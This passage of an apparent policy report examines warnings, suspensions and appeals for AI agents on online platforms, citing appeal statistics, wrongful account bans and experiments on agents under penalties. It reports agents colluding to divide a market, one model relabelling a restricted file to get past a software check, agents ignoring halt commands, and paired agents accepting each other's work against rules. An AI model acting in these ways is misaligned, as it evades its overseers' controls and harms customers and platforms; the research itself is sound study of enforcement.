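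Article 23 comes closest to requiring a sanction ladder. As reproduced in *Measures against misuse*, it requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and only after a warning. This part of Article 23 doesn't cover breaches of a platform's own rules, but platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Flooding a forum with duplicate reports is not illegal, so Article 23 would not have guaranteed Ines's agent a warning.

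The same article requires a platform to stop processing complaints, after a warning and for a reasonable period, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. If an agent automatically contested every sanction, its operator could lose the right to be heard when a sanction was wrong.

### How often appeals succeed

Platforms covered by the Act must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse, though small firms are exempt. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025. A tenth of the appeals were duplicates, and without them the rate would be 47%.

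Dispute bodies overturn decisions more often. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). User Rights, based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, according to Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights.

| Source | Cases counted | Decided against the platform |
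|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 165 million internal appeals, over two years | 30% |
| Automattic | 8,288 appeals by Tumblr users, July to December 2025 | 42% |
| European Commission | Closed cases at outside bodies (Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Fewer than 150 account suspensions after seeing the content | 35% |
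| Eder and colleagues | User Rights cases with a substantive legal review, 2025 | 72% |

These rates measure different things. Many Appeals Centre Europe cases came from people who wanted a platform to take down someone else's post. When users contested the removal of their own content, the rate was 52%. The Centre also made 7,378 default decisions, in which it found for the user because the platform had not sent the content. If these counted as ordinary wins, its rate would be 88% instead of 59%.

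The figure for suspensions is the most relevant to a sanction ladder but the least reliable. More than 5,000 suspension disputes were eligible, but the Centre could review fewer than 3% of them. Platforms may have sent evidence mainly when it was easy to find or supported them. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* quotes the Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, as saying platforms often blame "operational limitations".

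Graduated sanctions make a review harder because a ban can rest on several earlier strikes. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform only for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms have replied that repeated sharing of violating content falls outside Article 21, but the Centre disagrees. If a forum bans an account after three strikes and the second was a mistake, a reviewer who sees only the third will probably uphold the ban. In a case like Ines's, no single report would look like a violation, because the offence was sending so many.

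A successful appeal should therefore also correct the account's record. In one case from Romania, the Centre found that a TikTok post wasn't hate speech and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike, which TikTok did. Correcting the record matters most for short suspensions. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case, so a one-day suspension would be long over, but a wrongful strike could still lead to a ban for the next minor offence.

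Winning an appeal does not always change the platform's decision. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of those against Meta.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Commission's 30% covers only decisions that someone appealed. People who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is not an error rate for all platform decisions.

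Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them appeal, and the platform reverses 300 of those suspensions, a reversal rate of 30%. If every appeal decision is correct, at least 300 suspensions were wrongful, but the total is unknown because some wrongly suspended users may not have appealed.

| Share of wrongly suspended users who appeal | Wrongful suspensions | Error rate | Reversal rate |
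|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 3% | 30% |
| Half | 600 | 6% | 30% |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 30% | 30% |

In general, if e is the share of sanctions that are wrong, and a and b are the shares of wrongly and rightly sanctioned users who appeal, then

reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if a and b are the same, as in the bottom row, where one in ten of each group appeals. It is higher than the error rate if innocent users appeal more often than guilty ones, and lower if they appeal less often, perhaps because they don't understand what they are accused of.

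Reviewers' mistakes also distort the reversal rate. If the reviewers in the example had caught only half of the wrongful suspensions that reached them, the 300 reversals would mean that 600 of the 1,000 appellants had been wrongly suspended. A platform can lower its reversal rate by issuing fewer wrongful suspensions or by upholding more of them on appeal, and readers can't tell which happened from the published rate alone.

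A platform could estimate its error rate much better by having people review a random sample of all its sanctions, including those that nobody appealed. It would still have to say what the rate is a percentage of, such as all removals or all posts. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites two figures from Meta. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two in ten of its removals may have been mistakes. Meta later reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Both figures could be true of the same platform. If users post 10,000 items and the platform removes 50, including 7 by mistake, the mistakes are 14% of removals and 0.07% of posts.

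### Appeals answered by machines

Complaints about Meta's account bans grew in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March that it would give AI a larger role in judging violations and handling appeals, and that it later laid off staff who had done that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

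Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. If software alone rejected the appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, the rejection seems inconsistent with Article 20.

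Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September. SmarterArticles, drawing on reports by CBC and The Canadian Press, says Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. Meta never told her which rule the Facebook account had broken. She paid for a subscription that promised better support but reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* (2026) also reports that she could not reach a human.

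Nobody outside Meta has established why it disabled Ault's accounts, so her case can't show whether the ban was a mistake. If it was, her appeal was very unlikely to correct it. She couldn't explain why the rule didn't apply to her because she didn't know what the rule was, and a reviewer with nothing new to consider will usually reach the same result.

Other cases are clearer because Meta later reversed its decision. It deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, after hackers had taken control of the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees. Constantin reports that nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. The information needed to correct the mistake evidently existed, but Meta had failed to act on it through its ordinary process.

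Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for all five bans The New York Times raised. This could well be true. Newspapers hear about the worst cases, and a handful of them can't show whether software makes more mistakes than people do. But even if the new tools make better first decisions, that doesn't justify using the same kind of tool to decide appeals, because it would often repeat the original mistake.

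In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their reasons or attach supporting evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to make its changes, which include a text box and the option to attach up to three files. These changes should help correct errors, but the Vaccaro experiment gives little reason to expect a text box to make users feel more fairly treated.

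Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers Meta's improvements superficial and lists unjustified account suspensions among the remaining problems. Her earlier article, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026), reported that Meta was suspending accounts without clear reasons, and that critics accused it of censorship because the suspensions often affected queer and progressive accounts. If Meta gave clear reasons, outsiders could check whether bias or a crude detector caused the suspensions.

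A developer whom Google wrongly banned in November 2026 fared better. On 28 November, Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled one of his accounts while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), Google claimed that a bot had created or used the account along with several others. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and Google restored the account within a day.

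Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made an error unrelated to the account holder's use of AI. It also said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning first, then lose access to that service only. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that a false positive can still lock someone out of their email, photos and everything else, and that most people's only recourse is the appeal form.

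Google responded by letting more people unlock suspended accounts by text message, without human involvement. That may be enough for this kind of mistake. A code sent to the owner's phone helps show whether the owner still controls the account, which is evidence the original detector didn't have. A code would not help Hanson, whose dispute was over whether her business was deceptive. Machines can probably handle appeals that depend on a fact they can check, but they are much less suited to appeals about what a rule means or whether a penalty is deserved, at least when they have only the original evidence.

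### When the suspended account belongs to an agent

Appeals should correct errors for AI agents too, and in some ways more easily than for people. An agent's operator may have a complete log of what it did. Ines could show that every search had returned an error, and the forum could check her log against its own server records in case she had altered it. She could also run the repaired agent on the same tests to show that it no longer files duplicates, while a person can only promise to behave better.

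One appeal may also help correct many other mistakes. If a detector wrongly suspends a thousand agents because they share a harmless habit, a single operator who explains the habit gives the platform enough information to restore them all. The platform would have to search for the matching cases itself, because many of the other operators won't have read their notices.

Agents will make reversal rates even harder to interpret. Suppose that in the middle row of the table, where 6% of suspensions are wrong, every operator automates appeals. All 10,000 suspensions now go to review, and the reversal rate falls from 30% to 6%, although the platform makes as many mistakes as before. The new rate matches the true error rate, but reviewers have ten times as many appeals to read and may start rejecting them without much thought.

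Some wrongful sanctions could be impossible to appeal to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, and a Hungarian dispute body has rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack. The nearest equivalent for an agent is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, causing it to break the rules. The agent's operator would have a strong case for leniency but might find no outside body willing to hear it.

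Google's text message check would also be a poor fit. Dunnagan could answer the accusation that a bot was using his account by showing he was a person. Ines can receive a text message too, but that would only prove her agent has an operator. She would still need to show the agent was allowed on the forum and had kept to its rules.

The effect of feeling fairly treated, if it is real, applies to the operator, who can resent a curt notice, decide that reasonable people run the forum, or move her agent elsewhere. The effect may be weak even for her. Katsaros and colleagues explain that fair treatment matters to people because it signals that they belong to a group and have some standing in it, and that people dealing with outsiders care more about the result. A company that runs agents on hundreds of platforms may care only about getting its accounts back.

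The effect has not been shown in AI agents. The Twitter survey and the appeals experiment both studied people, and the explanation based on belonging and self-worth gives no reason to expect the same effect in a program. An agent could still benefit from one part of a fair procedure, a clear statement of which rule it broke, because it can act on that information for as long as it remembers it. To test whether respect has any further effect, a researcher could send two groups of agents notices with the same reasons and instructions, wording one group's politely and the other's curtly, and compare the groups' later violations.

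## Experiments and simulations with AI agents under sanctions

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments in which AI agents face penalties, with conflicting results. Graduated sanctions sharply reduced collusion between agents in a simulated market. In the public goods game, however, punishment made agents slightly less cooperative, although it usually makes people more cooperative. The market experiment deserves the most attention because it includes warnings, rising penalties and a way back to good standing.

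### A market with a sanction ladder

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had AI agents run pairs of competing firms that make the same two products. Each round, a firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The more the two firms make together, the lower the price. Economists call this set-up Cournot competition. One firm can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The agents have instructions to maximise long-run profit and can't send each other messages.

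Both firms earn more if each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival. The table shows the profits per round, calculated from the demand and costs in a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this experiment copies.

| What the firms do | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete in both products | $1,444 | $1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | $1,800 | $1,800 |
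| Firm 1 also makes 20 units of Firm 2's product | $2,000 | $1,200 |

Dividing the market raises prices from about $63 to $70, so customers pay for the extra profit. The arrangement counts as collusion because each firm passes up an immediate gain. Firm 1 could earn another $200 this round by entering Firm 2's market, and staying out makes sense only if Firm 2 also stays out of Firm 1's market.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with ordinary competition. A complete division of the market scores 4.

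In the runs with a sanction ladder, a program monitors the firms' output for signs of division. It first issues a warning, which costs the firm nothing. If the signs continue, it fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The last step suspends the firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms can also move back down the ladder. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits, but it gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated. The ladder has no appeals process, so a firm that the program wrongly flags can only wait or change its output.

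The researchers compared this ladder with a market that had no rules and with one where every prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. Each condition had 90 runs, split evenly among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Sanction ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
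| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Under ordinary competition, a firm in this market would make 1.75 units of its cheaper product for each unit of the other. The reported specialisation scores imply a ratio of roughly 4.7 for the more specialised firm without rules, and roughly 2.1 under the ladder. The ladder lowered the average collusion score in all six pairings. Under the written ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

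### What could have caused the drop

The fines were large enough to deter a firm that wanted to maximise its profit. Dividing the market earns each firm 356 dollars a round more than competing. A 35% fine takes 630 of the firm's 1,800 dollars, so dividing the market earns less than competing if the program fines the firm in more than about 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, 20% of rounds is enough. As the deterrence condition implies, the program has to catch the firm less often at each step up the ladder.

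Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Its detection rules triggered another 244 requests for suspension, which it refused because the firm hadn't shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row. The experiment is mainly a test of warnings and fines. It gives little evidence about suspension, the step that forums use most, and none about permanent bans.

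Every prompt also contained a notice with the firm's current status, its rival's status and advice on recovering, which was to make both products and avoid lasting specialisation. Once a firm reached the stage of fines, the notice also gave the penalty rate and the total the firm had paid. In round 25, a notice to one GPT-5 Mini firm still showed a penalty rate of 100%, although the firm's most recent fine, of 1,442 dollars, was in round 11. The agent could therefore respond to the threat of a fine long after it was last fined.

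Few platforms communicate warnings this clearly. Ines's agent might never see the moderator's warning, while the agents in the market could not miss theirs. They also had up to 30 rounds of market history and their own saved notes. The experiment therefore shows what graduated sanctions can do when the offender has a memory and constant reminders, but not what would happen to a stateless agent whose operator receives an email.

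The ladder also differed from the written ban in several ways at once. The ban described collusion and mentioned "regulatory scrutiny", but it named no penalty and gave no feedback on the firm's conduct. The ladder added detection, feedback, advice and fines. A group that received the same notices without the fines would have shown how much the fines contributed. Another with a flat fine of 35% or 100% would have shown whether raising the penalty in steps mattered. Without those groups, the result supports enforcement over a bare prohibition but doesn't show whether escalation helped.

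Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the ladder before the main experiment. They tried several versions, discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best candidates on a second family of models. They then fixed the design and collected new runs, which sensibly guards against reporting a lucky result. But the experiment compares a ladder tuned for this market with a ban that they don't describe tuning in the same way. They also ran small tests of how prominent the fines should be and how the credits should work. The paper doesn't report the results, so it doesn't show whether giving agents a way back to good standing helped.

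Specialisation and concentration both trigger sanctions and determine the collusion score, so an agent could improve its score by making just enough of the second product to satisfy the program. Profits offer a partial check. The two firms' combined profit fell from 79,829 dollars per run to 66,815, but this drop includes fines as well as any loss from weaker collusion. Measuring what customers paid could give a clearer answer.

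### A written rule that agents obeyed

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, found that a written rule can work very well without any penalty. In the experiment, an AI agent holds an organisation's restricted file and needs a specialist to work on it. The agent can use a specialist inside the organisation or send the file to one outside, which the rules prohibit without approval. Sending the file outside always earns 10 points, while the researcher varied the reward for handling it internally between 2 and 10.

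| Rule | Episodes with a violation (of 384) |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checks the file's original permissions | 0 |

The detailed rule was more explicit than the market's ban about how an agent might try to get round it. Under the rule, summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not remove the restriction. An agent could also ask for approval and still earn 9 points, only one less than by breaking the rule. In the market, a firm that gave up division would lose about a fifth of its profit and had no approved way to earn as much. A clear rule may be enough when the agent has a good lawful alternative, but the market suggests that a ban becomes much weaker when obeying it means a large loss.

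Two methods produced no violations. Agents given the detailed rule never tried to send the file improperly, while agents under the software that checked original permissions tried in 51 episodes and were blocked every time. The software contained the agents but showed no sign of deterring them, since attempts were about as common as violations had been with no rule. The agents had been told that they could choose another action after a refusal. In 44 of the 51 episodes, the agent went on to finish the task lawfully.

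The weaker software had a loophole: relabelling a file could make it appear unrestricted. Of the 32 episodes in which this software blocked an agent at least once, 8 still ended in a violation. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. In one example, it recognised that the rule blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it. No one had told it to look for a workaround. Similarly, an agent suspended from a platform with open registration might evade the suspension by creating a new account.

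A separate experiment suggests that publishing a limit can lead some agents to request the full amount even when they need less. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no request could count for more than 30. When the agents couldn't see this limit, those that needed less than 30 and aimed to maximise the group's welfare asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 decisions. When they could see it, they asked for exactly 30 in 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought the number to zero. A forum that publishes "a warning after 20 duplicate reports" might therefore do well to add that agents should not treat the 20 as an allowance.

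### When agents punish each other

In the public goods games that researchers have run with AI agents, the agents punish one another, as people do in the laboratory versions, and no central program imposes penalties.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to repeat a 2006 experiment that let people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven agents play for 15 rounds, and each receives 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep. In the group with sanctions, an agent can pay one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. The runs took place from January to March 2025. The table compares some of the models with the people in the original experiment.

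| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B cooperated as much as people did, but almost never punished anyone. Its contributions also barely changed when the researchers made punishment weaker or more expensive, although they ran each variation only once. Punishment probably had little to do with its cooperation. GPT-4o also chose the group with sanctions almost every time, and then handed out only rewards.

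The least cooperative models were reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem before answering. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. One explanation it gave for contributing nothing was that its group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". If this explanation reflects how the model decided, a credible penalty might have changed its behaviour. But o1-mini mostly avoided the group where it could have been penalised, much as an operator might move an agent to a forum with no moderators.

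Teo removed this choice of group and compared games with and without punishment. In earlier studies of people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 of 20 tokens. In Teo's simulations, published in June 2026, the option lowered contributions at all six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024. The drop ranged from 0.25 tokens for the smallest model to 2.32 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and was 0.51 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

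Poor targeting may explain part of this. At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Some people do this too, often in revenge for an earlier punishment, but Teo found no sign of revenge among the models. In two of the three cases, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a punishment made no consistent difference.

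Another, simpler possible explanation is that the agents didn't know about the punishment when they decided how much to contribute. None of the contribution prompts in Teo's appendix mentions it. If the agents in the punishment games received those same prompts, they could have noticed a penalty only as an unexplained drop in their earnings. The results would then provide very little evidence about deterrence, which requires an agent to expect the penalty. Teo also notes that the software counted any unreadable punishment decision as zero, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher.

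Small details of the set-up can also change how a model plays, so any single result of this kind calls for caution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran several games with open-weight models. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models began with contributions close to people's, but none matched people's by the end. In another game, swapping the order of two actions in the prompt reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

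Several differences between the experiments might explain why these results differ from those of the market experiment. In the market, a program applied fixed rules and fined firms that showed signs of dividing the market. In Teo's game, contributing more could attract more punishment, so contributing less was a reasonable response. The market agents also read about their penalties in every round and had instructions to maximise profit, so fines gave them a reason to change their behaviour, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal.

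The effect of model strength is harder to judge. Stronger models may be better at working out both that a penalty makes a violation unprofitable and that free-riding is profitable when nobody enforces the rules. That would fit both o1-mini's behaviour and the market results. Researchers could test this by adding the market's stated fines to the public goods game and running weak and strong models under the same rules.

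For platforms, these games are mainly evidence against letting AI agents police each other. A forum that suspended accounts after enough complaints from other agents might never suspend anyone if the agents preferred to praise each other. It might also suspend its most active contributors.

### Asking an agent to leave or stop

A suspension notice is only a request unless the platform also cuts off access. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often AI agents comply with such requests. Each agent had a harmless task, such as checking free disk space, and valid login details for a server. When the agent logged in, the server displayed a notice with one of three commands: "deny" (leave), "throttle" (continue slowly) or "warn" (continue, but take note). In other trials, the server let the agent start work and then sent "halt".

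| Model | Left after "deny" | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, usually failed to connect properly and noticed the "deny" command in only 3 of 20 trials, and it didn't leave in any of them. Without a notice, agents nearly always completed the task, so the notice made the others leave. But a model's obedience at login did not predict whether it would stop when asked. GPT-4o-mini always obeyed at login but ignored every request to halt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least obedient of these four at login but usually stopped when asked.

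Whether the OpenAI models noticed the request depended on where it appeared. They never mentioned it when it came at the end of a command's output, as a message from a platform probably would. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but finished the task anyway. Showing an agent a notice is therefore not enough to make it stop, even if the agent acknowledges it.

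The milder commands had even less effect. Agents that received "throttle" worked no more slowly than agents that received no command, and none said it would slow down. In 100 trials with "warn", no agent mentioned the warning to its operator. A warning, the lowest step of a sanction ladder, accomplishes nothing if the agent neither changes its behaviour nor passes the warning on, and the next violation then looks like defiance. A platform should contact the operator directly instead of relying on the agent to do so.

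None of the agents left when the command word in the notice was changed to "throttle" or "warn" and the rest stayed the same. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five trials when it had only the task, but in one of five when its instructions added that the owner had approved the check. GPT-4o-mini left every time in both versions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also left in both, reasoning that the server's own notice carried more authority than a claim in its prompt. An operator might be able to make some models ignore a platform's notices just by telling them they have permission.

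Munirathinam also tested a program that monitors an agent's incoming messages and shuts the agent down as soon as a halt command appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the same models stopped voluntarily in 28 of 120. This is as expected, because the program leaves the agent no decision to make. But the program has to run on the operator's side. A platform can do something similar by blocking the account, which stops the agent from posting but leaves it running.

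### How memory changes the response to a penalty

A stateless agent forgets its penalties, but it also forgets any bad habits it picked up. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to show how much this can matter.

Two agents repeatedly check each other's work on short pieces of code. Under the rules, an agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. But each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, and the logs are at least ten times as long as one message. The partner therefore can't send the complete log, and an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting the work. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the quality of the work, so it earns points for accepting good work but not for rejecting it. Most pairs eventually break the rule and start accepting each other's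 work.

Cahyono waited until a pair had done this twice, saved the agents' memories, and restarted the same pair under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
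| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was certain and cancelled out the reward for accepting good work, so a purely calculating agent had nothing to gain from breaking the rule. Without an explanation, the penalty had no significant effect on any of the models. Adding a message that named the violation greatly reduced violations by GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models, and the drop for Gemini could be chance. No condition tested the message alone, so the explanation might have worked on GPT-6-Luna without the penalty. The result still supports giving agents a clear reason for a sanction, regardless of whether doing so makes the sanction seem fairer to their operators.

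Some agents kept violating the rule purely out of habit. After learning that rewards had ended, a DeepSeek agent that had come to treat the violation as the rule wrote in its private reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but the effect would be temporary if the reward remained. When two fresh agents played with rewards, they began colluding within five episodes in all 15 DeepSeek runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs. Deleting only part of the memory was less reliable. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past conversations with its partner, but DeepSeek kept colluding at nearly the same rate whichever part Cahyono removed.

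Replacing one of the two agents, as a platform does when it bans one offender and admits a newcomer, also had limited success. With the rewards gone, the newcomer always obeyed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted work improperly in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. With rewards in place, the newcomer learned to do the same. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned faster than it arose between two fresh agents.

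Repairing the fault worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, then planted mistakes in one agent's work. Across the three models, agents that had been colluding accepted this faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They went back to proper checking immediately, without any penalty. Ines's agent was in a similar position because the forum's broken search page prevented it from checking for earlier reports. Repairing the page would probably do more than another suspension.

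Memory can also make agents less safe when nobody is punishing or rewarding them. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory committed more safety violations than agents without it when both processed the same emails in the same order. The researchers caution that the mix of emails changed over time, so it is hard to say how much of the growing gap came from accumulated memories.

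These experiments suggest that statelessness can help correct an agent's behavior as well as hinder sanctions. A reset may remove the problem if the agent learned from past interactions to break a rule, but the agent will make the same mistake after every reset if the fault is in its instructions or on the platform, as with Ines's agent. A moderator usually can't tell which is the case, but the operator can find out by running the agent with and without its saved memory.

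None of these studies tested what happens when an agent forgets only its penalties. Cahyono's agents kept their full memory whenever they faced a penalty, and the agents in the market saw their sanction status in every prompt. A useful experiment would delete only the record of past sanctions, then remind the agent of its status in half of the runs to see whether that restored the sanctions' effect.

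### Missing comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare graduated with flat penalties for AI agents, or to test an appeal. Johnson built graduated sanctions into a simulated knowledge base, but no agent ever misbehaved enough to trigger them. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates ten agents that harvest a shared resource and can punish each other. It compares strong punishment and low tolerance with weak punishment and high tolerance, so severity and tolerance change together. The settings were also chosen to be close to the point where the resource collapses, so that differences in governance would show up. This is useful for studying how punishment works, but any effect may differ in size on a platform that isn't close to collapse.

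The Cournot market would suit both missing tests. Researchers could give every firm the same notices and vary only the fines, with one group facing the rising scale and others a flat 35% or 100%. To test appeals, they could wrongly fine some competing firms and let half of them contest the fine with their production records. The wrongly fined firms' later behavior would be the most interesting result, because a firm that loses money while obeying the rule has less reason to keep obeying it, and a successful appeal might restore that reason.

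Social penalties also need testing. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes simulations in which an agent with little authority refuses a request from the agent directing it, or records its disapproval. These simulations could show whether disapproval changes an agent's conduct when it doesn't affect the agent's earnings or access.

Any such test should include several current models, because most of the results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models also differ in how they behave. The same explained penalty reduced collusion to 19% in one of the three models Cahyono tested but left it above 80% in the other two. A sanctions ladder that works on agents running one model could therefore fail on a forum where most agents run another.

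## Cases of AI agents warned, suspended or banned on real platforms

In the experiments, AI agents received clear notices but nobody could appeal, while real platforms have tended to offer appeals without explaining to operators what went wrong. The cases below are all from 2026, and most began with a misconfigured agent or a detector that mistook an agent for an attacker.

### Moltbook's puzzle

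Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its operator's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw agents connect to Moltbook. The operator installs a set of instructions from Moltbook, and the agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries it out. Some operators write their own posting scripts instead of using OpenClaw.

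On Moltbook, an account that submits a post may have to solve a puzzle before the post becomes public. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions its researchers gave their own Moltbook agents, which describe the puzzle as an arithmetic word problem disguised with stray symbols. The agent has to strip out the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and submit the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. The puzzle is presumably meant to keep out accounts with no AI behind them, since language models can usually solve it and simple scripts can't.

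The researchers also warned their agents that ten failures would lead to a suspension. If Moltbook counts them over an account's lifetime, an agent that fails one puzzle in twenty would reach ten failures after about 200 posts, however well it behaves otherwise.

In February, Moltbook suspended an agent called PulsedMedia_Vainamoinen for one day because it failed to answer the puzzle, and labelled this "offense #1". Its operator, MagnaCapax, appealed in a GitHub issue titled *Account Suspension Appeal*. The account posted through fixed scripts, which checked each reply from Moltbook for a few expected items, such as confirmation that the post had gone through. They had no code for recognising or answering a puzzle. MagnaCapax asked what the puzzle looks like, where to find it in the reply, how to send an answer and whether any documentation exists.

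Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the puzzle first appeared in them on 25 February, about two weeks after this suspension. Moltbook therefore apparently punished accounts for failing a step that its instructions didn't yet describe.

The next appeal on GitHub, *Suspension Appeal*, came from How1337ItIs, the operator of GanjaMon, an agent that Moltbook had suspended for a second offence. How1337ItIs admitted that the agent had sent raw requests to Moltbook instead of going through OpenClaw, and described a complete rebuild. The new version recognises a puzzle, passes it to Google's Gemini model, submits the answer and records the attempt in the agent's memory. It also waits at least three hours between posts. How1337ItIs wanted the account back in time for a programming contest that ended on 15 February.

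Copies of the two appeals saved on 12 and 13 February show no reply from Moltbook, though it may have answered later. Neither operator denied failing the puzzle, so the penalties were not false positives under Moltbook's rule, and both appeals were closer to requests for technical support.

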